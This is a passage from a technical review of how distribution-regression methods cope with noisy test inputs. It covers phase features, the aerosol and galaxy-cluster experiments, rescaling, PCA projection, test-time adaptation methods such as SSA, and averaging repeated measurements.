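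Deconvolution methods handle this problem by ignoring frequencies where the estimated length is too small. Delaigle uses a threshold of n^(−1/4), which is 0.32 for 100 samples and corresponds to σω ≈ 1.5 for a single-valued bag. The phase features of Law and colleagues have no threshold. Applying a threshold separately to each test bag would make the features the model receives depend on the noise, so it is safer to choose the frequencies beforehand, based on the expected test noise.

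This weakness affects Law and colleagues' own statistical test, which is based on phase discrepancy. The test reports a difference too often when two samples have the same clean distribution but very different amounts of noise. Law and colleagues attribute this to bias in the estimated phases.

### The reviewers' objections

A conference reviewer of the paper by Law and colleagues points out that checking whether a variable is indecomposable could be harder than the original problem. With only noisy samples, this check is impossible, because any symmetric part of the signal looks the same as noise. For regression, a practical substitute is to compare phase features with Fourier features on held-out bags with little noise. If the phase features predict as well, the part of the signal they discard wasn't needed.

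Another reviewer asks how much it matters that different distributions can share a phase function. Law and colleagues give an example in their appendix, with the densities

f₁(x) = x² exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) and f₂(x) = |x| exp(−|x|)/2

The two distributions have characteristic functions (1 − ω²)exp(−ω²/2) and (1 − ω²)/(1 + ω²)². Both functions are positive when |ω| is below 1 and negative when it is above 1, so both distributions have a phase function of 1 in the first range and −1 in the second. Yet their variances are 3 and 6, and neither distribution contains an SPD component that could account for the difference. Delaigle and Hall's assumption of smallest variance would rule out the second distribution, but phase features don't include that assumption, and a regressor that uses them gives both distributions the same prediction.

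Law and colleagues consider such cases contrived and restrict their theory to distributions that the phase function determines uniquely. The reviewer calls the justification for this "quite insufficient" and asks whether the restricted set includes enough distributions of practical interest. No simple description of that set exists yet. This gap matters less for regression than for deconvolution, because two distributions with the same phase function cause an error in regression only if both occur in the data with different targets.

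The same reviewer wanted a link to the theory of reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, which supports the usual distances between distributions. The appendix gives this link only for the case where both clean distributions are single points. Law and colleagues write that the interpretation is less clear in other cases.

The third reviewer missed a consistency result, meaning a proof that the estimates approach the right values as the data grow. The 2017 paper by Nghiem and Potgieter supplies part of the answer. It proves that the estimated phase function converges to that of the clean variable as the number of samples grows, even if each sample has noise of a different size. For a single clean value and Gaussian noise, their formula for the variance of the error reduces to

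(1 − exp(−2σ²ω²))/(2N exp(−σ²ω²))

The exponential in the denominator is the squared length of the pair, so the variance grows very quickly once the pair is short. The proof is for a single variable but also applies to bags of vectors at any fixed frequency, because a phase feature depends on each sample only through the single number ω · x.

This shows that the features converge as each bag grows, but not how well a regression on them performs when there are many bags of limited size. *Improved learning theory for kernel distribution regression with two-stage sampling* (Bachoc, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) bounds that error for representations that meet a "near-unbiased" condition, and proves the condition for three classes of kernel based on optimal transport and average embeddings. Averaged Fourier features are exactly unbiased. A phase pair is a ratio, and its average length in the table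 above falls to 0.83 at σω = 2 and 0.37 at σω = 2.5, so phase features would need a separate proof. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Noisy Proxy Covariates* (2026) offers a natural framework for one, because its theory of distribution regression treats a finite bag as a noisy stand-in for its distribution.

### Methods that allow other kinds of noise

The restriction to SPD noise is needed because nothing else about the noise is assumed to be known. Vashistha and colleagues instead assume that the analyst knows its distribution. Their method adds noise from that distribution to samples from a model of the clean variable, rather than removing noise from the data, and adjusts the model until the two noisy distributions match. The noise then needn't be symmetric, and its characteristic function may be negative, or zero at isolated frequencies, so uniform rounding error is acceptable. For bags,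 the equivalent step would be to add the known test noise to clean training bags.

*Don't Match the Noise* (Farahi and Vashistha, 2026) allows unknown noise of any shape but needs both a noisy and an exact value for each sample in a random "audited" subset. Its method computes the distance between two distributions from all the noisy samples, then corrects it using the measured effect of the noise on kernel values in the audited subset. On average over the choice of subset, the result equals the distance that exact values for every sample would give. The method also removes a constant offset, which phase features can't do. In a simulation where the clean values had a standard deviation of 1, the correction was more precise than using the audited samples alone when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.5. From about 1 upwards, using the audited samples alone was better.

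Measuring two related quantities at once can also replace the symmetry condition. *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (2020) proves that the clean distribution is recoverable, up to a constant shift, when the noise in one part of each observation is independent of the noise in the other. The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the noise distribution, but it requires conditions on the clean signal. Sixteen-band pixels could in principle meet the independence requirement if the bands fall into two groups with separate sources of error.

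## How well do phase features hold up on noisy test sets?

Symmetric noise leaves the phase features of an infinitely large bag unchanged, but real bags are small. Law and colleagues tested these features on two regression problems, predicting aerosol levels and predicting the masses of galaxy clusters. In both, they trained the models on unaltered bags and added Gaussian noise only to the test bags.

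### The aerosol experiment

The MISR1 aerosol dataset described earlier has 640 training bags and 160 test bags, each with 100 pixels of 16 features. For each test bag and each feature, Law and colleagues drew a noise variance at random between zero and c times that feature's variance over the whole dataset. *Learning with Approximate Kernel Embeddings* (Sejdinovic, 2017) gives the range of c as 0 to 3. At c = 3, the noise variance averages 1.5 times the feature's variance. For each value of c, Law and colleagues tested the fitted models on 100 noisy copies of the test set.

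The comparison covered four models, each with settings chosen by three-fold cross-validation. Two are ridge regressions on features at random frequencies, and two are networks that learn their frequencies. One model of each kind uses Fourier features, and the other rescales each cosine-sine pair to length one, which gives phase features.

| Model | Frequencies | Clean RMSE | Effect of noise in the test bags |
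|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier ridge | Random | 0.079 | Large loss of accuracy |
| Phase ridge | Random | 0.085 | Clear but much smaller loss |
| Fourier network | Learned | 0.101 | Similar to the phase network |
| Phase network | Learned | 0.101 | Almost none |

The clean errors are averages over ten data splits. The mean predictor's RMSE is 0.206, so the ridge regressions explain about 85% and 83% of the target's variance, and the networks explain 76%. Fourier ridge is a strong baseline. *Two-stage Sampled Learning Theory on Distributions* (2014) reports an RMSE of 0.079 for a similar kernel method on aerosol data, and 0.075 to 0.085 for the best earlier methods.

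Law and colleagues attribute the networks' larger error on clean data to the small dataset. Whether the networks' extra robustness makes up for this error depends on the noise. If a network's RMSE stays at 0.101, it becomes more accurate than Fourier ridge once Fourier ridge's error rises by more than 28%, and more accurate than phase ridge once phase ridge's error rises by more than 19%. The networks still explain most of the variance, so their stability isn't merely the result of nearly constant predictions.

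### Why the ridge regressions lost accuracy

Fourier ridge's prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the bag's features. Noise shrinks the features. If they all shrank by 30%, the prediction would move 30% of the way towards the constant. The actual shrinkage differs between frequencies and between bags, so the errors follow this pattern only loosely.

Phase ridge corrects the shrinkage but enlarges the random error in short pairs. Sejdinovic gives this larger error as a reason to learn the frequencies, explaining that random phase features have a large variance because the method divides by an estimated length.

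A simulation by Law and colleagues shows both effects. They drew bags of 1,000 samples from two skewed distributions with the same mean and variances of 0.5 and 0.25, then added noise with a variance of up to 0.1. They measured the distance between the features of every pair of bags. The most common distance between phase features was close to its noise-free value, but individual distances varied considerably. The aerosol test is much harder because it has a tenth as many samples per bag and far more noise.

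### Why the Fourier network was robust

The Fourier network never rescales its pairs, yet it was about as robust as the phase network. To see why, Law and colleagues computed the lengths of its pairs on the original test bags and on bags with noise at c = 3. The lengths were close to one, so rescaling would have changed the features very little.

Noise shortens a pair unless its frequency is low. The next table shows this for a single feature with variance 1 and noise with variance 1.5, which is the average noise variance at c = 3. The bag has 100 pixels with the same clean value, and angles are in radians.

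| Frequency | Length of the noisy pair | Turn if the clean value changes by 1 | Typical random error in the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2 | above 1 |

At a frequency of 0.25, Fourier and phase features are nearly identical. Rescaling helps most at intermediate frequencies such as 1, where the pair is much shorter but its angle is still fairly accurate.

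Random frequencies can easily fall in that range. With 16 features of variance 1 and a length scale equal to the median distance between pixels, a typical frequency has length 0.71, and the noise shortens its pair to 0.69. This fits the result that phase ridge was more robust than Fourier ridge. The actual lengths depend on the length scale that cross-validation selected.

Low-frequency features mostly measure the bag's mean, with almost no loss. In the first two rows of the table, a change of 1 in the clean value turns the pair by about eight times the random error, the same ratio as for the mean itself. The two networks may therefore have worked much like a regression on the average pixel, which could also explain part of their larger clean error.

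In this experiment, the choice of frequencies apparently mattered more than normalisation. Sejdinovic draws the same conclusion on a slide in the 2018 talk, calling learning the frequencies "key for robustness to noise". But the experiment doesn't show that the frequencies have to be learned. Ridge regression on low random frequencies or a regression on the average pixel might have been just as robust, but the comparison included neither. The networks were also trained differently from the ridge regressions, so the frequencies may not account for the whole difference in robustness.

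### Why the learned frequencies were low

Law and colleagues suggest that the original data contained symmetric noise, for example from cloudy pixels, and that the Fourier network learned to ignore it. Two details of the experiment complicate this explanation.

First, lengths close to one on the original bags are weak evidence that the network ignores noise, because some of the numbers in each pixel don't vary within a bag. According to *Attention-Based Multiple Instance Regression for Remote Sensing* (Uriot, 2019), 12 of the 16 numbers are reflectances, which measure how much light the area reflects in different spectral bands. The other four are solar angles, which are the same for every pixel in a bag. A frequency that acts only on the angles therefore gives a clean pair of length exactly one, however high the frequency is. The noisy bags are more informative because the added noise makes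 the angles vary from pixel to pixel.

The second is the training penalty. Law and colleagues penalised large weights in both layers of the network, and the first-layer weights are the frequencies, so the penalty favours low frequencies on any dataset, noisy or not. The target may also depend mainly on the average pixel, in which case the network has little use for high frequencies. The lengths alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

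### The dark matter experiment

The second problem is to predict a galaxy cluster's mass from the line-of-sight velocities of the objects in it. The 5,028 clusters come from MultiDark, a dark matter simulation. Viewing them from several directions gave 15,000 bags. Law and colleagues used about 9,000 for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing, and kept all views of a cluster in the same set.

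The researchers ran each method 500 times, with 50 sets of random frequencies for each of 10 data splits. Within a run, all methods used the same 75 frequencies except for a scale factor, which the researchers tuned on the validation set along with the ridge penalty. Some models applied a second Gaussian kernel to the bag's features so that the prediction could depend on them nonlinearly. These are the mean squared errors on clean test bags, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The mean predictor's error is 0.16.

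| Representation of the bag | Ridge regression | With a second Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier features | 0.033 (0.030–0.037) | 0.018 (0.015–0.019) |
| Phase features | 0.021 (0.018–0.024) | 0.021 (0.017–0.024) |
| Mean velocity | not tested | 0.032 (0.028–0.036) |

With plain ridge regression, phase features gave a 36% lower error than Fourier features. Law and colleagues conclude that removing the symmetric part of each distribution made the signal easier to recover with this model. They add that the symmetric part also seems useful, because Fourier features did slightly better than phase features when a second kernel was added to each.

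Another explanation is that rescaling, which divides each pair by its length, gives phase ridge a nonlinearity that Fourier ridge lacks. When a second kernel makes both models nonlinear, the advantage of phase features disappears. This suggests that much of the gain came from the nonlinearity rather than from removing noise. On the aerosol data, where a second kernel barely lowers the error, phase features brought no gain on clean bags.

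### Why the mean was robust

Law and colleagues repeated the noise test on the galaxy clusters. They report that phase features were robust again, and so was the model that received only the mean of each bag.

The mean is robust because independent errors with mean zero largely cancel when averaged. With 100 samples and noise of the same variance as the feature, the error in the bag's mean has a standard deviation one tenth of the feature's. Noise doesn't shrink the mean as it does Fourier features, so no correction is necessary.

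The mean works poorly when extreme errors are very frequent. With Cauchy noise, the average of 100 errors is as widely spread as a single error, so larger bags don't help. Phase features still work because each sample contributes a cosine and a sine, which stay between -1 and 1. Nghiem and Potgieter describe a similar difference in linear regression, where their moment equations need distributions with four finite moments but the phase-based equations do not. An analyst who expects only moderate errors has less reason to prefer phase features to the mean.

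The mean predicts a cluster's mass with an error of 0.032, so it explains 80% of the variance. This is surprising because, if the velocities were positive and negative equally often, the mean would be close to zero for every cluster and would predict almost nothing. The inputs are therefore probably unsigned speeds. For Gaussian velocities centred on zero, the average speed is 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the mean measures the spread. This would also explain why phase features predict mass well although they discard the variance of the bag.

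If the inputs are speeds, the noise test is less realistic. The experiment added symmetric noise to the inputs themselves, which leaves their mean unchanged on average. A telescope's error would instead affect the signed velocity, before the sign is dropped, and would therefore raise the average speed. An error with the same variance as the velocities would raise it by 41%, and larger bags would not reduce this increase. Neither the mean nor phase features would cancel the telescope's error.

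### How strong is the evidence?

Both experiments used Gaussian noise that was independent between samples, the kind that phase features can cancel. They show that the method works in finite bags when its assumptions hold, but not how often real noise meets those assumptions. For example, every pixel in a bag has the same solar angles, so a real error in an angle would affect the whole bag and rotate its phase features. The experiment instead gave each pixel its own error, and such errors mostly cancel.

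Averaging also reduces the noise for any model that relies on the average pixel value. Even at c = 3, the noise in a 100-pixel average has a standard deviation only about 12% of the feature's.

The aerosol data are the only real measurements in these two regression experiments. The dataset is small, with 800 bags from 35 ground stations, about 23 from each. A random split therefore puts bags from nearly every station in both the training and the test set, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy at a new station.

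One conference reviewer of the paper by Law and colleagues found the idea elegant and worth publishing, but wrote that the method doesn't show "decidedly superior" testing or regression performance on any real dataset, though it works well on real data with synthetic noise. After reading the other reviews and the response to them, the reviewer raised the score by a point and wondered whether the first assessment had been too harsh. The criticism still holds for regression. Phase ridge had a slightly larger error than Fourier ridge on the original aerosol bags, and the best model on the simulated clusters used Fourier features.

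Robustness to real noise could be tested with a second version of the aerosol data, MISR2, which Uriot describes. Its bags contain only cloud-free pixels, so models trained on MISR2 and tested on MISR1 would face real clouds that were absent in training. Uriot used both datasets, but only to compare regression methods.

### Replications and later work

No one seems to have published an independent replication of either noise test. The aerosol experiment should be fairly easy to repeat, because the first author's repository, *phase_learn* (account hcllaw), contains the data and example code for phase ridge and both networks. The code is for Python 2.7, which is no longer supported, and the repository lists no example for the galaxy clusters.

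Later statistical work has used the phase function more than phase features for bags. Nghiem and Potgieter's method for linear regression sets a threshold on length, as deconvolution methods do. It uses frequencies only up to the point where the estimated length of the target's characteristic function falls to about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 observations, and gives lower frequencies more weight.

Recent work on distribution regression mostly uses other representations. Uriot's network learns how much weight to give each pixel, and did better than earlier methods on three of five remote-sensing datasets. Adding simple summaries of each feature, such as its mean and average square, improved accuracy, but with diminishing returns. *Bayesian Additive Distribution Regression* (Linero, Murray and Bose, 2026) uses decision trees to define many regions, and describes a bag by the share of its samples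 in each. It treats measurement error as the uncertainty from small bags, not as noise in the individual samples. Such noise would move samples between regions and change the shares, and larger bags would not correct this.

Wang, Liu and Ding (2026) return to averaged random features without rescaling in *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features*. On 41 real classification datasets, their basic method with a second Gaussian kernel reached an average accuracy of 93.4% after 0.7 seconds of training. The exact kernel method reached 94.0% but took 255 seconds. They added no noise to the test bags, so these results measure speed and accuracy on clean inputs.

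They also tested a way of choosing frequencies without a neural network. It draws a large pool of random features, scores each by how useful it is for the task, and keeps the best. In simulations, this improved accuracy by several percentage points in many cases with ten features, but hardly at all with 50 or more. The scores don't account for noise, but an analyst could also score each frequency by how well it survives the expected test noise. That might give ridge regression some of the networks' robustness.

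Wang and colleagues also found that test bag size matters much more than training bag size. In their simulations, accuracy rose only slightly when training bags grew from 2 to 100 samples, but substantially when test bags grew. A regressor can average out sampling errors over many training bags, but it must make each prediction from a single test bag. For the aerosol problem, larger test bags would be easy to obtain, because a circle with a radius of 20 km contains about 31,000 pixels of 200 by 200 metres. Larger test bags would reduce the random error in phase features and in the bag's mean, but not the shrinkage of Fourier features.

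## What can normalisation, projection and averaging do for ordinary inputs?

Phase features need a bag of samples, but most regression inputs are a single list of numbers. No useful representation of such an input is immune to additive noise, so rescaling, projection and averaging can only reduce its effect.

### Why exact invariance fails for a single input

Suppose a representation R is unaffected by noise, so that R(x + ε) = R(x) for every error ε that can occur. Gaussian noise can move x to any other point x′, though large moves are rare. R(x′) must then equal R(x) for every x′, so R is constant, and a regressor that takes R(x) as its input can do no better than predicting the mean.

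Limiting the size of the noise doesn't solve the problem. If errors never exceed 0.1, R must agree at any two points up to 0.1 apart. If the clean values fill a range without gaps, a chain of such steps connects any two of them, so R is constant over the range. The argument fails only if the clean values have gaps between them. For example, if they are whole numbers and every error is below 0.5, rounding removes the noise completely.

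A representation can also be exactly invariant to noise that changes the input only in certain ways. If a faulty sensor adds the same unknown offset to every feature, the differences between features stay the same. Phase features similarly rely on the noise being symmetric positive definite (SPD), meaning that its characteristic function is positive.

This advantage disappears for a single input. Each cosine-sine pair already has length one, because cos² + sin² = 1, so the rescaling that Law and colleagues use changes nothing, and the phase features of a one-sample bag are ordinary Fourier features. When σω = 1, noise moves such a pair by a mean squared distance of 0.79, compared with 0.01 for the phase pair of a 100-sample bag whose samples all share one clean value.

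### Rescaling by the spread of the test inputs

Noise increases the spread of the test inputs, so an analyst might rescale them to have the same standard deviation as the training inputs. In the linear example y = x, with clean training inputs of variance v = 1 and test noise of variance σ² = 1, the noisy test inputs have variance 2. Rescaling multiplies each by 1/√2, or 0.71, and cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.59, compared with a lowest possible error of 0.5.

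| Test noise σ² | Unchanged readings | Rescaled readings | Best possible | Rescaled, if the extra variance is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.51 | 0.94 | 9.75 |

Rescaling shrinks the noisy readings too little, because the best factor is 1/(1 + σ²) and rescaling uses its square root. This gives the readings the same spread as the clean values, but good estimates of the clean values should vary less. Once σ² exceeds 3, the rescaled model does worse than the mean predictor, whose error is 1.

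An analyst who knows that all the extra variance is noise can get the lowest possible error by squaring the rescaling factor. This amounts to regression calibration with σ² estimated from the rise in variance. If the extra variance is real variation in the inputs, the unchanged model has no error and any rescaling adds some. At σ² = 4, the squared factor would raise the error from 0 to 3.2.

If the training inputs are noisy too, the fitted slope is already below 1. Rescaling the test inputs then makes the overall slope the geometric mean of the best slopes for the training noise and for the test noise.

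### Normalisation inside a network

At test time, batch normalisation rescales features using means and standard deviations stored from training, so noise in the test inputs doesn't change these values. The BN-adapt method recomputes them on test batches, which applies the rescaling above at each normalisation layer. With 64 inputs per batch, the estimated standard deviation typically has a random error of about 9%.

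Layer normalisation treats each input separately and is similar to scaling each vector to unit length. Suppose an input has many independent features of variance 1, and each receives noise of variance 1. The noise roughly doubles the vector's squared length and turns it about 45 degrees from the clean vector (a cosine of about 0.71). Scaling restores the length but not the direction, so a linear model makes about the same error as with test-set rescaling.

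When noise varies between inputs, scaling each vector to unit length works better than scaling the whole test set by a single factor, because a vector's length indicates how noisy it is. If half the inputs are clean and half have noise of variance 4, the average error per feature is 0.55 with unit-length scaling and 0.85 with a single factor.

After normalisation, the model can no longer use the input's length, which harms predictions if the target depends on the input's overall size, such as the total brightness of an image. With few features, the lengths of clean inputs also vary too much for the noise level to be estimated from length, and normalising a single feature leaves only its sign.

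### Projection onto the signal's directions

If the clean inputs vary in only r of d dimensions, projecting the inputs onto those r dimensions removes the noise in the others without losing information about the target. The average squared length of the noise vector falls from dσ² to rσ², a 95% reduction when r = 5 and d = 100.

How much projection improves predictions depends on how strongly the model responds to the noise that projection removes. In the earlier example with two identical inputs, the clean data lie on a line, and projecting onto it replaces both readings with their average. The model with weights 10 and −9 then behaves as if its weights were 0.5 and 0.5, so the error from noise of variance 0.01 falls from 1.81 to 0.005. The model that already has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 doesn't improve. More generally, ridge regression on clean inputs gives no weight to directions in which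 those inputs don't vary, so projecting the test inputs doesn't change its predictions.

A Gaussian kernel benefits much more from projection, because it depends on the total distance between inputs. With length scale ℓ = 2 and σ = 0.5, noise in 100 dimensions reduces the average score of a training point identical to the clean input to 5% of its noise-free value. After projection onto five dimensions, the average score is 86% of the noise-free value.

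Analysts usually find the directions by principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by the variance of the training inputs along them. Principal component regression then fits a linear model to the leading components. *On Robustness of Principal Component Regression* (2019) shows that this works even when inputs are noisy and partly missing. When no values are missing, its bound on the training error is roughly proportional to r divided by the smaller of the number of examples and the number of inputs. The analysis includes the noisy test inputs, without their targets, in the PCA step. *On Model Identification and Out-of-Sample Prediction of Principal Component Regression* (2020) also studies predictions for new, noisy inputs.

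These results depend on the signal occupying few dimensions. Kausik and colleagues point out that real data are only approximately low-dimensional, or may lie on a curved surface that a flat projection can't represent. Projection also keeps all the noise in the retained directions, so it does little against noise that resembles the signal, such as the smooth disturbances in the electron maps.

### What a discarded direction costs

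PCA ignores the targets, so it may discard a direction that varies little but strongly affects the target. Suppose the clean inputs have variance p along a direction, and the target changes by β for each unit of movement along it. Dropping the direction adds β²p to the mean squared error. Keeping it at full weight adds β²σ² from the noise. Dropping it is therefore better only if the noise variance σ² is larger than p, and shrinking it is better than either. These are the errors for p = 0.1 and β = 1:

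| Noise variance σ² | Keep at full weight | Drop | Shrink by p/(p + σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.083 |

With β = 10, every error in the table would be a hundred times as large. A rule that keeps the directions explaining 99% of the input variance depends on neither β nor the test noise.

Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2024) take the target into account when choosing directions. Their method in *Out of the Ordinary*, Spectral Adapted Regressor (SpAR), changes only the last layer of a trained network, which is a linear regression on the learned features. It identifies directions in which the features vary much more in the test set than in training, because errors in the fitted weights harm predictions most there.

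Removing a direction from the weights eliminates the variance of the estimated weight along it, but introduces bias if the target depends on that direction. SpAR uses the unlabelled test inputs to estimate and compare these two effects. Suppose the true weight along a direction is 0.5, and the training data are so limited that its estimate has variance 1. If the test features also have variance 1 along this direction, keeping it adds 1 to the expected squared error, while removing it adds 0.25.

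SpAR assumes covariate shift, so its comparison omits the error that measurement noise adds even when the weight is correct. With plenty of training data, the variance of the estimate is near zero, so SpAR keeps the direction. If the correct weight is 0.5, the clean features have variance 0.01 along that direction and the test noise has variance 1, keeping the direction adds 0.25 to the error, while dropping it would add 0.0025. SpAR improved predictions on synthetic and real datasets, but the gains on the real ones were small.

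### Aligning the features of a regression network

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using unlabelled test inputs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes input shifts, including corruptions and sensor changes, as the most widely studied setting. Most methods are for classifiers. Many adjust the model to make its class probabilities more confident, but a regressor that outputs a single number has no class probabilities.

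*Test-Time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts the network until its features have the same distribution as in training. The paper found that regression networks use few feature dimensions. In a network with 2,048 features trained to read house numbers from photographs, only 353 features varied, and these spanned 14 dimensions. A network that predicted age from faces used 76 dimensions.

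This is partly because a regressor has to produce only one number. Earlier work had also found that training with squared error gives less varied features than classification does. ReLU also sets many features permanently to zero. In a transformer whose final features don't pass through a ReLU, the regression features spanned 503 of 768 dimensions, compared with 544 for a classifier.

Unused dimensions make simple alignment unstable. The usual measure of mismatch divides by the variance of each feature, so it becomes huge or undefined when that variance is near zero. Adachi and colleagues avoid this by aligning only the main directions, a method they call significant-subspace alignment (SSA):

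1. After training, compute the mean and covariance of the features in the last hidden layer. Store the mean, the K directions with the most variance, and the variance λₖ along each. The default is K = 100.
2. Give each direction a weight αₖ, equal to 1 plus the size of its effect on the prediction.
3. Pass a batch of 64 test inputs through the network, subtract the stored mean from the features, and compute their mean mₖ and variance sₖ² along each direction.
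4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss ½ Σ αₖ[(mₖ² + λₖ)/sₖ² + (mₖ² + sₖ²)/λₖ − 2], which is zero when every mean and variance matches.
5. Repeat for the remaining batches, changing only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers.

The tests of SSA covered four kinds of shift. One network was trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits. A network that predicts age was tested on face images with 13 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. Networks that predict head angles were trained on images of one gender and tested on the other, and a model of Californian house prices was trained on inland areas and tested on coastal ones. The table gives R² scores, on which always predicting the mean scores about 0. The last column gives the scores after tuning the network with test labels.

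| Shift | Unadapted | BN-adapt | SSA | Tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.511 | 0.874 |
| Faces with Gaussian noise | −2.536 | 0.510 | 0.580 | 0.635 |
| Head angle, other gender (average) | 0.706 | 0.746 | 0.778 | 0.915 |
| Inland to coastal house prices | 0.605 | 0.318 | 0.639 | 0.729 |

Only the second row tests added noise. An R² of −2.536 means that the unadapted network's mean squared error was 3.5 times that of the mean predictor. The scores under impulse noise and shot noise were almost identical, at −2.539 and −2.522. In a plot, the unadapted features for corrupted faces collapse almost to a single point, so the network was probably giving nearly every face the same age, about 1.6 standard deviations from the average. This seems to differ from the pattern Kang and colleagues found, in which features often shrink until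 the prediction settles near the training average.

BN-adapt and SSA both correct such an offset, which probably explains much of their gain. The choice of directions also matters. R² under Gaussian noise was only 0.377 when Adachi and colleagues aligned the 100 raw features with the most variance instead of the 100 main directions.

Rescaling with BN-adapt almost halved R² on the housing data. Coastal areas differ from inland ones, so giving their features the same mean and spread removes useful information. The same problem could arise if a test batch contained only elderly faces, because alignment would pull their features towards those of an average face.

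Adachi and colleagues assume covariate shift and list this assumption as a limitation. Heavy noise hides details such as wrinkles, so the best prediction for a noisy face should be closer to the average age. Alignment instead restores the full spread of the features, as test-set rescaling does in the linear example. This could explain most of the gap between SSA and the network tuned with labels. If predictions had the same correlation with age as the tuned network's but were as spread out as the true ages, their R² would be 0.59, close to SSA's 0.580. A simple test would be to shrink SSA's predictions towards the average.

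### Successors from 2026

*Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) extends SSA in two ways. It matches the correlations between the main directions as well as the variances, and it adds an optional term that controls how much of the features falls outside those directions. Averaged over the 13 face corruptions, R² was 0.583 for SSA, 0.604 for the extended method without the optional term, and 0.619 with it.

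The optional term is meant to suppress noise that leaks out of the main directions, but it didn't help against Gaussian noise, where R² was 0.621 without the term, 0.605 with it and 0.589 for SSA. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two papers' average R² for SSA, which is 0.731 in the original and 0.583 in the later one. The paper also proves that good alignment limits the change in the average prediction, but individual predictions can still be badly wrong.

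*Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues, 2026) adapts SSA to networks that replace slow engineering simulations and may output a million numbers at once. The method aligns all the main directions instead of a fixed number, giving more weight to those that affect the output more. It also keeps eight training examples, chosen to cover as much of the feature space as possible, and penalises changes that increase the error on them. Importance weighting on the same examples sets the size of the adjustments.

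This improved predictions by up to 7% on unfamiliar designs and operating conditions. Importance weighting makes sense there because the inputs themselves change. With a noisier sensor, it could select the wrong adjustment, as it selects the wrong line in the cubic example.

### Kernel features learned from noisy inputs

Kernel PCA finds the main patterns of variation in the similarities between inputs, so it can follow curved structure. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Noisy Proxy Covariates* studies regression on these patterns when every input is noisy and only some have targets. The method computes similarities between all N inputs, takes the s leading patterns as features, and fits a ridge regression to the n labelled examples.

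Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/j^q. Leaving out constants, the bound on the error is

s^(−q) + (1/N + C)/r² + s/n + λ

Here C grows with the noise in the inputs, r is the gap between the s-th eigenvalue and the next, and λ is the ridge penalty. Keeping more patterns reduces the first term, the error from leaving patterns out, but increases s/n, the error from estimating their weights. With the best s, these two terms fall as n^(−q/(q+1)), which is n^(−3/4) for q = 3. The whole error falls this fast only if N is large enough and the input noise shrinks as n grows. If the noise stays fixed, the theorem may not apply.

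The required amount of data and level of noise are extreme. With 10,000 labelled examples and q = 3, the best s is about 10 and the target error is about 0.001. If the gaps between eigenvalues are regular, r is about 0.0001, so N would have to be far above 10¹¹ and C far below 10⁻¹¹. The paper doesn't claim that such strict conditions are necessary, and its simulations show gains with much less data. They used ten inputs whose clean values followed a smooth low-dimensional pattern. These are the normalised RMSEs:

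| Standard deviation of the noise | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | Exact inputs, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| 0.40 | 0.176 | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.054 |

Under mild noise, a thousand inputs brought the error nearly as low as that of a model with exact inputs. Under stronger noise, the error levelled off at more than twice that model's error. Unlabelled inputs can therefore help locate the signal, but they can't remove the noise from an individual reading. The theory assumes the same measurement process throughout, so it doesn't cover differences in noise between training and test inputs.

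### Averaging repeated measurements

Averaging repeated readings of the same case reduces the instrument's noise, which enlarging the dataset doesn't do. The average of m readings with independent errors has noise variance σ²/m. In the linear example with σ² = 4, averaging four readings cuts the error of the model fitted to clean inputs from 4 to 1, and averaging sixteen cuts it to 0.25. Also shrinking the averages by the best factor gives errors of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for one, four and sixteen readings.

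Averaging preserves real differences between cases, so unlike rescaling, it doesn't require the analyst to know whether extra variation is real. It also works without the redundancy between features that projection needs. Independent errors partly cancel when averaged, which is also why the mean of a bag is robust.

Averaging m readings doesn't cancel the errors they share. If each reading has noise variance σ² and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the noise variance of the average is σ²(0.25 + 0.75/m), which never falls below a quarter of σ². Ten blood pressure readings from one visit may all be high because the patient was nervous, so readings from several days are more useful.

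Repeated readings also let the analyst estimate the noise variance σ², which is half the average squared difference between two readings of the same case if their errors are independent. The analyst can then use this estimate to calculate the shrinkage factor. Errors shared by both readings cancel in the difference, so the estimate doesn't include them.

With a nonlinear model, the analyst can average the readings before predicting or make a prediction from each reading and average the results. For the sine wave sin(kx) and four readings, the mean squared errors are:

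| kσ | One reading | Average the readings first | Average the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.118 | 0.156 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.393 | 0.497 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.675 | 0.614 |

Under moderate noise, averaging the readings works better than averaging the predictions, because it reduces both the scatter and the flattening of the wave, while averaging the predictions reduces only the scatter. Under very heavy noise, averaging the predictions has the lower error because its output shrinks towards the mean, but both methods then do worse than always predicting the mean, which has an error of 0.5.

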